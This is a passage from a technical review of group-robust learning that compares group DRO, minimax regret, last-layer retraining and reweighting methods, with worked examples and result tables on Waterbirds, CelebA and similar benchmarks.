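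- If d/n₊ is much smaller than |μ|², the ordinary max-margin classifier has a vanishing error on both classes.
- If it lies well between |μ|² and |μ|⁴, the ordinary classifier misclassifies almost the entire minority, but one with a suitably larger margin for the minority has a vanishing error on both.
- If it is much larger than |μ|⁴, no choice of margins does better than guessing.

Group DRO without regularisation gives the ordinary max-margin classifier, so in the middle case it fails on data where a better linear classifier is attainable. Even with the best margins, the classifier's confidence estimates became less accurate in simulations as the imbalance grew.

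Both papers treat imbalance between classes, so they do not address the tilted boundary that rare subclasses cause in Waterbirds.

### A group that is always the worst

More data does not help if a group's labels are partly random. Return to the earlier threshold example, where the true label is positive above 0 in group A and above 1 in group B, and suppose that 30% of B's labels, chosen at random, are wrong. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, the errors are

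A: t/4    B: 0.3 + 0.1(1 − t).

A's error never exceeds 25% and B's never falls below 30%, so B is the worst group at every threshold. Group DRO therefore gives B all the weight and chooses t = 1, which minimises B's error regardless of A's.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss. B's regret is its error minus its lowest possible error of 30%, which gives 0.1(1 − t), and A's regret is t/4. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal, at t ≈ 0.29. The table takes B to be 10% of the data.

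| Objective | Threshold | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0% | 40.0% |
| Largest error | 1 | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Largest regret | 0.29 | 7.1% | 37.1% |

Compared with minimax regret, group DRO improves B by 7 percentage points and worsens A by 18. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) describes minimax regret as a special case of Słowik and Bottou's formulation with allowances.

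Outliers and poisoned examples can distort group DRO in a similar way, because one example with a loss of 50 adds about 0.9 to the average loss of a group of 56 examples.

### What regret costs

Minimising the largest regret does not guarantee a low loss. A group with a high unavoidable loss can have a small regret while its members still receive poor predictions. Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret selects the arguably worse classifier. One classifier has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.4. The lowest achievable losses on the groups are 0 and 0.4. The first classifier's largest regret is 0.5 and the second's is 0.51, so minimax regret selects the first, although the second is far better on one group and almost as good on the other.

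The method also needs an estimate of each group's lowest attainable loss, which is hard to get for a rare group. In a linear regression with noise variance 1, 20 features and 50 examples, the best fit to the group has an average training loss of about 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 instead of 1 leaves 40% of the noise in the estimated regret. With 20 examples or fewer, the fit is perfect, so the method subtracts nothing. The limitation is serious because, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, annotators tend to disagree more about rare groups, so the groups with the fewest examples often have the noisiest labels.

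The lowest attainable loss on a subclass is practically zero, so minimax regret is the same as group DRO for subclasses, even with unlimited data. Minimax regret gives no protection against images of landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds on land.

Regret has a statistical advantage under the squared loss. Agarwal and Zhang prove that if every group makes up at least 1/B of the data and the set of models is convex, the largest regret approaches its minimum at a rate of B/n, where n is the number of examples. The worst-group loss in general approaches its minimum no faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and a smallest group of 5% (B = 20), B/n is 0.002 and 1/√n is 0.01, ignoring constants.

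### When the loss and the error disagree

Group DRO minimises a surrogate loss, and a lower worst-group loss can come with a higher worst-group error. The earlier example with a narrow and a wide group shows this under the squared loss. Suppose the wide group makes up 65% of the data.

| Method | Narrow loss | Wide loss | Narrow error | Wide error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.50 | 16.4% | 15.7% |
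| Group DRO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 8.9% | 18.8% |

Group DRO lowers the worst-group loss from 0.71 to 0.58 but raises the worst-group error from 16.4% to 18.8%, so the gap in error is negative. Group DRO's higher error arises because groups with equal squared losses have unequal errors when one group is more spread out, whereas ERM's lower error is a coincidence of the group sizes. With the logistic loss, group DRO can similarly put weight on a group with no errors, such as the earlier one whose examples all had m = 0.1.

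The mismatch is more damaging when an adversary can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. Hu and colleagues proved that under the 0–1 loss, this form of DRO ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate. They also showed that if the learner may use any function, then under common surrogate losses some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest average error. For a linear classifier and a convex surrogate, the DRO solution is the ERM classifier for a steeper loss, which rises faster on badly misclassified examples.

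The calculation is short when the ball is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary's best weight for an example with loss ℓ is proportional to e^(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the size of the ball. The example's pull on the classifier is then proportional to e^(ℓ/γ) times the slope of ℓ, which is the slope of γe^(ℓ/γ). For the logistic loss and γ = 1,

e^ℓ = 1 + e^(−m),

so the robust method gives the same classifier as ERM with the exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, an example at m = −5 pulls about twice as hard as one at m = 0. Under the exponential loss it pulls 148 times as hard. The classifier becomes more sensitive to outliers without becoming more robust in its error rate.

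Fixed groups escape this result because the adversary cannot reweight individual examples, so the location of the mistakes matters. When the adversary may change only the group proportions, within a moderate distance δ measured by the Pearson divergence, the worst-case error is

R + √δ · √(Σ_g p_g (R_g − R)²),

where R is the average error. For δ = 0.5 and the earlier pair of classifiers with an error rate of 1%, the worst-case error is 1% when the mistakes are spread evenly over the groups and 8.0% when they fill a subclass.

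Hu and colleagues confirmed the difference with linear models on four datasets, using subclasses as groups. On satellite images, the worst-case error over group proportions was 62.1% for ERM, 66.2% for DRO with a divergence ball and 50.5% for the group version. On all four datasets, DRO with the divergence ball did worse than ERM on average, and the group version did better.

### Protecting every large enough subpopulation

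Without group labels, a designer can try to protect every subpopulation above a given size. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe a standard objective of this kind, the conditional value at risk at level α:

max over q of Σ_i q_i ℓ_i, with q_i ≤ 1/(αn) and Σ_i q_i = 1.

The adversary puts the maximum weight on the examples with the highest losses, so the objective equals the average loss of the worst fraction α of the data. No group that makes up at least α of the data can have a higher average loss, and this bound requires no other assumption about the groups.

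The bound is often too loose to be useful. Under the 0–1 loss, the objective is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. In the two-feature example with a 5% minority, ERM has an average error of 5.4% and group DRO has 15.9%. At α = 0.05 the objective is therefore 100% for both classifiers, although their worst-group errors are 76.8% and 15.9%. The objective differs between them under a surrogate loss, but the 5% of examples with the highest loss may include many from the majority and any that are mislabelled. The method loses the main benefit of known groups, which is that they prevent the adversary from selecting individual examples.

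### Estimating the groups by clustering

Sohoni and colleagues recover some of that benefit by estimating the subclasses. They train a neural network with ERM, cluster each class's examples by the network's final features, and run group DRO with the clusters as groups.

The argument for clustering is that if a classifier has different errors on two subclasses, their features must be at least partly separable. If the features had the same distribution in both subclasses, a classifier using them would have the same error on both. When each subclass has its own Gaussian distribution in a known feature space, and each example is weighted by its probability of belonging to each subclass, the worst-group training loss provably approaches its minimum at a rate of about 1/√n, as it would with the true subclass labels.

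In practice, the result depends on the features. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 40.3% |
| Group DRO, clusters from the ERM network | 53.7% |
| Group DRO, clusters from a separately pretrained network | 87.3% |
| Group DRO, true subclasses | 89.3% |

With the ERM network's features, one cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of it. Good performance on the cluster could therefore hide poor performance on the men. With the pretrained features, the share rose to 93%, but the ERM features gave better results on the other three datasets. Across the four datasets, clustering with the ERM features reduced the worst-subclass error by 22% on average, while using the true labels reduced it by 51%.

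Clustering can also reveal subclasses that nobody had labelled. In most runs on images of skin lesions, it separated out a group of benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. Group DRO did not improve performance on this group, even with true subclass labels, so knowing about a difficult subclass is not always enough to classify it more accurately.

### Training twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues train a model with ERM, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model in which each of these examples counts several times. They stop training the first model early because an ERM model eventually makes no mistakes on separable data.

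The method assumes that the mistakes come mainly from the groups that need help. In the two-feature example with a 5% minority, ERM makes about 540 mistakes on 10,000 examples. Of these, 384 are on the minority, so the selected examples are 71% minority and include 77% of that group. If a random 2% of the labels were wrong, nearly 190 mislabelled majority examples would also be selected, and the second model would give them extra weight.

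Across four image and text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than ERM's. Liu and colleagues chose the settings, including the number of extra copies, by worst-group error on a small validation set with group labels, and they found those labels essential.

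### Partly labelled, omitted and mislabelled groups

The designer can also use a small set of group labels for training, in two ways. One is to run group DRO on the labelled examples alone, which keeps the groups accurate but makes the shortage of examples worse. If a random tenth of the Waterbirds training set had group labels, only about six of those images would show waterbirds on land. The other is to train a model to predict the group and use it to label the remaining examples. This uses all the data but assumes that the labelled examples are representative, and some of the predicted groups will be wrong.

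A group that the designer has omitted has much weaker protection. If it makes up a share s of a recorded group with loss R_g, its loss can be as high as R_g/s. For example, if a recorded group has a 5% error rate, every prediction can be wrong for an omitted subgroup that makes up 5% of it.

Mislabelled groups cause a milder form of the same problem, because the majority examples that make up most of the recorded minority mask the true minority's loss. In the earlier two-feature example, random errors in 10% of the recorded attributes raised group DRO's minority error from 15.9% to 25.0%. A designer who knows the error rate can correct the estimated losses. In this example, only 32.1% of the recorded minority is genuine, and 0.6% of the recorded majority belongs to the minority. If the recording errors do not depend on the features, the true difference between the two groups' losses is the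 recorded difference divided by 0.321 − 0.006, or about 3.2 times as large.

The correction also multiplies the sampling error by 3.2. If losses vary equally within both groups, estimating the difference with the same accuracy takes about four times as many examples as it would with correct labels, even after allowing for the larger size of the recorded minority. If annotators make most of their errors on unclear backgrounds, the recording errors depend on the features, and the corrected losses will be biased however many examples there are.

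## What experiments with linear classifiers on fixed features show

Most of the accuracies quoted so far come from whole neural networks, where a new objective changes both the features and the weights on them. Keeping the features fixed isolates the effect on the weights. The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. Training only that layer, with the earlier ones frozen, matches the theory because the loss is convex, and comparing the number of features with the number of examples gives a first idea of whether the data are separable. The random-feature and principal-component experiments on Waterbirds were tests of this kind.

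### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

In the standard experiment, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network with ERM, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one by logistic regression to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

This can work only if the ERM network has learned the core feature. The check was to replace the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data, in which bird and background agree in 95% of images, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network that had never seen a minority image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

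Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data from the validation set. The smallest Waterbirds validation group has 133 images, so a balanced subset has 532 images for 2,048 features. They fitted the last layer to ten such subsets and averaged the weights. They used an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero. They chose the penalty's strength by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation set.

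The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over five runs. The CivilComments training set has 269,038 online comments. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether it mentions a demographic identity.

| Dataset | ERM network, worst | ERM network, average | New last layer, worst | New last layer, average | Group DRO network, worst | Group DRO network, average |
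|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4% | 98.1% | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8% | 95.3% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 0.3% | 82.8% | 74.7 ± 0.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6 ± 0.6% | 92.1% | 70.1 ± 0.8% | 87.2% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

Training only a new last layer on ERM's features matched group DRO on three datasets and closed most of the difference on MultiNLI. The table does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the group DRO results are for whole networks trained with group labels on the full training set, while the new last layers were trained on validation data. In Waterbirds, the validation data contain 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. A direct test would train the last layer on the same examples with ERM, fixed weights and group DRO.

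### Why the last layer needs fresh examples

When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data for training the last layer from the network's own training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%. The network had already fitted those images, so their features differed from those of new images in the same group. Withholding the blond men from the network's training and using them only to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 89.0%.

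The theory assumes that a group's training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the features come from a network that has memorised the rare group, and changing the last layer's objective does not fix this.

Other variations agree with the earlier analysis of regularisation and subsampling. Without the ℓ1 penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, a last layer fitted to one balanced subset reached about 85%, and averaging three such layers gave 88.6%. Training every layer from scratch on the balanced data gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds, because the dataset is far too small to train a whole network.

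The fixed features also limit what any last layer can achieve. With features from a network trained only on ImageNet, a general image collection, retraining reached 88.7% on Waterbirds but 73.1% on CelebA. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that a network can discard key attributes before its last layer. They trained the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

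### Gains from imbalanced held-out data

Balancing the groups requires group labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced only the classes. On average over the four datasets, this reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining, compared with 76% when they balanced neither classes nor groups.

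They also split the training data at random, trained a network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17% over a class-balanced network trained on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance and the method used no extra labels.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested two explanations for why last-layer retraining works. One relies on neural collapse, in which the training features of each class shrink towards their mean, and on the fact that gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier. If the features collapsed, the majority group would dominate each class mean and bias the original last layer. The held-out features would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might find a better boundary.

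The measurements did not support this. The features had not fully collapsed after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and the retrained last layer was still some distance from the max-margin direction after ten times the usual number. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. Because convergence is slow, ordinary last-layer training ends before reaching the limit in which ERM and group DRO coincide.

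Group balance better explains when retraining the last layer helps. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 5% to 100%, separately in the data used to train the network and the data used to retrain its last layer, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Its worst-group accuracy also followed that of a network trained at the same ratio, with average correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and about 0.74 on CelebA. Each setting had three runs. On Waterbirds, the held-out set was a fifth of the training data and contained only about 11 waterbirds on land before any adjustment.

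When neither stage used class balancing, retraining did not improve on ERM by more than one standard deviation on any of the four benchmarks. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments largely to a weak baseline, since the class-balancing method had damaged the original network. On Waterbirds, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar's main comparison used validation images, which are balanced between backgrounds.

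### What class balancing does to the groups

Subsampling the larger class can help or harm a rare group, depending on which class the group belongs to. In Waterbirds, subsampling the 3,682 landbirds to match the 1,113 waterbirds cuts the expected number of landbirds on water from 184 to 56. In CelebA, the blond men belong to the smaller class, so subsampling the non-blond class to the same size keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

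*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found the corresponding effects in whole networks. Class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. Sampling the smaller class more often, or giving it a larger weight in the loss, kept all the data, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training, probably because the networks overfitted the rare group within the smaller class.

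Retraining the last layer can repair much of this damage. Hill and colleagues started with a CelebA network that had very low worst-group accuracy after training with class weights. Retraining its last layer on class-balanced data brought that accuracy within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's.

### Minority groups with larger variance

The Gaussian models in earlier sections mostly give every group the same covariance. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues tested whether real features behave this way by fine-tuning networks and computing the largest eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction where the group's features vary most. Within each class, this variance was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group in every run, except for one CelebA class in one run. In nine of 12 runs, the class with the largest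 ratio of minority to majority variance also had the largest accuracy difference between its groups.

A minority group with greater variance along w would give group DRO an advantage over inverse-frequency weights, as in the earlier example with a narrow and a wide group. Variance in other directions doesn't affect a linear classifier's errors, so a minority that varies most in another direction may not give group DRO this advantage.

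Small samples also exaggerate the largest eigenvalue. For 100 uncorrelated features with variance 1, the true value is 1, but the sample value is typically about 5.5 with 56 examples and 1.4 with 3,498. Some of the measured difference may therefore be due to group size alone.

### Reweighting and subsampling on the same features

Welfert and colleagues compared ERM, inverse-frequency weights and subsampling on the same fixed features. Under their Gaussian assumptions, the lowest worst-group error for either balancing method is

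Φ(−½√(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)),

where Δ is the difference between the two class means on one background and Σ is the shared covariance. In the two-feature model this equals Φ(−m_c), which is also the group DRO error. They prove that with unlimited data, reweighting and subsampling have the same objective for any loss and any distribution, because both give every group equal weight.

The experiment used validation data and logistic regression with a strong ℓ1 penalty. One of the datasets was coloured MNIST, in which the task is to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9 and colour agrees with the label for 90% of images. The table gives worst-group error and its standard deviation over ten runs.

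| Dataset | ERM | Inverse-frequency weights | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 9.1 ± 0.0% | 5.4 ± 0.0% | 7.0 ± 0.4% |
| CelebA | 56.7 ± 0.0% | 21.7 ± 0.0% | 19.3 ± 3.1% |
| Waterbirds | 14.5 ± 0.0% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 9.9 ± 0.8% |

The two balancing methods have similar errors on CelebA and Waterbirds, as the population result predicts. On coloured MNIST, reweighting has the lower error, which is consistent with it using more data. ERM's error on Waterbirds is low because the validation images are already balanced between backgrounds.

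The choice of balancing method made more difference in experiments by Hill and colleagues, who retrained the last layer without an explicit penalty. On CelebA, group-balanced subsampling consistently gave higher worst-group accuracy than group-balanced sampling or weights. In the theory for separable data, weights also lose their effect without a penalty. However, the CelebA held-out set had nearly 10,000 images, so a linear classifier may not have been able to separate it.

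### Choosing a weight for every example

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method close to group DRO for the last layer. The method fits the last layer to examples without group labels, weighting each example i by its own q_i, and chooses the weights to lower the worst-group loss on a small set that has group labels.

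With an ℓ2 penalty, the fitted classifier changes smoothly with the weights. The effect of a small increase in q_i on the loss L_g of a labelled group is

∂L_g/∂q_i = −(∇L_g)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised training loss. If the result is negative, more weight on example i lowers the group's loss. The method combines these effects across groups, giving more influence to groups with high error rates, then updates the weights and refits the last layer. Computing H⁻¹ would be very expensive for a whole network but is affordable for one layer.

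The method needs few group labels, and it estimates each group's loss on examples that the last layer has not fitted. On average, its worst-group accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. The method combines the new objective with additional unlabelled data, so this improvement does not measure what group DRO alone would add.

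### Comparing the objectives in whole networks

The most systematic direct comparison with group DRO trained whole networks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They did not report average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with standard deviations over the five runs.

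| Dataset | ERM | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 78.0 ± 0.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% | 71.8 ± 1.4% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

Group DRO has the highest mean over the four datasets, 80.5% against 78.8% for subsampling, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the means are 81.3% for group DRO, 81.3% for reweighting and 82.2% for subsampling.

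Only 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain one of the negation words. Equal group weights raise their share of the objective to one half, and subsampling keeps 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this overcorrects for a mild spurious correlation, whereas group DRO can assign less extreme weights.

They also ran a linear simulation with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. Subsampling gave good worst-group accuracy. Reweighting did too, but only if training stopped early, which agrees with the theory for separable data.

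### How the choice of settings changes the ranking

Tuning also helped ERM. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% here, compared with 46.9% for the ERM network of Kirichenko and colleagues. The 50 combinations of settings and 60 passes through the data gave up to 3,000 candidate networks per run. Each was trained to minimise average loss, but the one reported as the ERM result was selected using group labels, by its performance on the worst group.

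Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this selection contributes by repeating it with average validation accuracy and, separately, by considering only networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The following worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four datasets, are the original means minus the drops they report.

| Selection | ERM | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
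|---|---|---|---|---|
| By worst-group accuracy | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| By average accuracy | 57.9% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 65.6% |
| Weak regularisation only | 64.1% | 66.4% | 77.3% | 70.2% |

Subsampling ranks first in the last two rows. It loses only 1.5 points under weak regularisation, while group DRO loses 10.3 and reweighting loses 12. The theory for linear classifiers on separable data predicts this pattern.

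Average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy in model selection, but worst-class accuracy may be a better one. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that selecting a class-balancing method by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They compared far fewer candidates than Idrissi and colleagues did, so the result may not extend to a full search.

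Selection is also noisy when the validation group is small. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men. If 50 networks all had a true accuracy of 88% on that group and made independent mistakes, the best validation score would be about 93%. Real networks make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the best validation score is still too high and needs confirmation on separate test data.

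### Reweighting tabular data

On tabular data, the word "reweighting" can refer to a method with a different aim. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated datasets with two groups, three other predictors and a rare event. They tested six classifiers, from logistic regression to neural networks, with weights equal to

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

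These weights make the event equally common in both groups. In one condition, the minority was 20% of the data and had an event rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. The formula gives positive examples a weight of 0.79 in the minority and 1.07 in the majority. Weighting each combination of group and label by its inverse frequency would instead give them weights of about 9.3 and 3.1, which favours the minority's positive examples.

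Across 3,000 repetitions, the minority's rate of missed cases rose by six percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but roughly three quarters of the narrowing came from this increase. Overall accuracy barely changed. The study did not include group DRO, and the earlier census experiment compared algorithms for group DRO, so neither shows how much the choice between ERM and group DRO matters on tabular data.

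### What a small test group can show

The standard deviations in these tables measure variation between runs. They do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. In the CelebA results of Welfert and colleagues, reweighting has a standard deviation of 0.0 because its solution involves no randomness. But its error of 21.7% comes from 39 mistakes on 180 blond men, so it still has a sampling error of about three percentage points.

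The last layers that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained scored 0.6 points lower than group DRO on CelebA, a difference of about one image. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group DRO scored 1.3 points higher than subsampling, a difference of between two and three images.

Comparing two classifiers image by image is more precise than comparing their accuracies, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose they disagree on 18 of the 180 images. For the difference to be significant in a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, one of them must be right on at least 14 of the 18, a difference in accuracy of 5.6 percentage points.

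Taking the minimum accuracy over groups adds a bias against methods that equalise accuracy across groups. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on both waterbird groups, each with 642 test images. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the lower of the two is on average 0.7 points below the true accuracy. The minimum has almost no such bias when one group is clearly the worst.

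The MultiNLI result is much less likely to be due to chance. Its smallest test group has 886 sentence pairs, and group DRO's 8.4-point lead over reweighting is about four standard errors even if the two methods' mistakes are independent.
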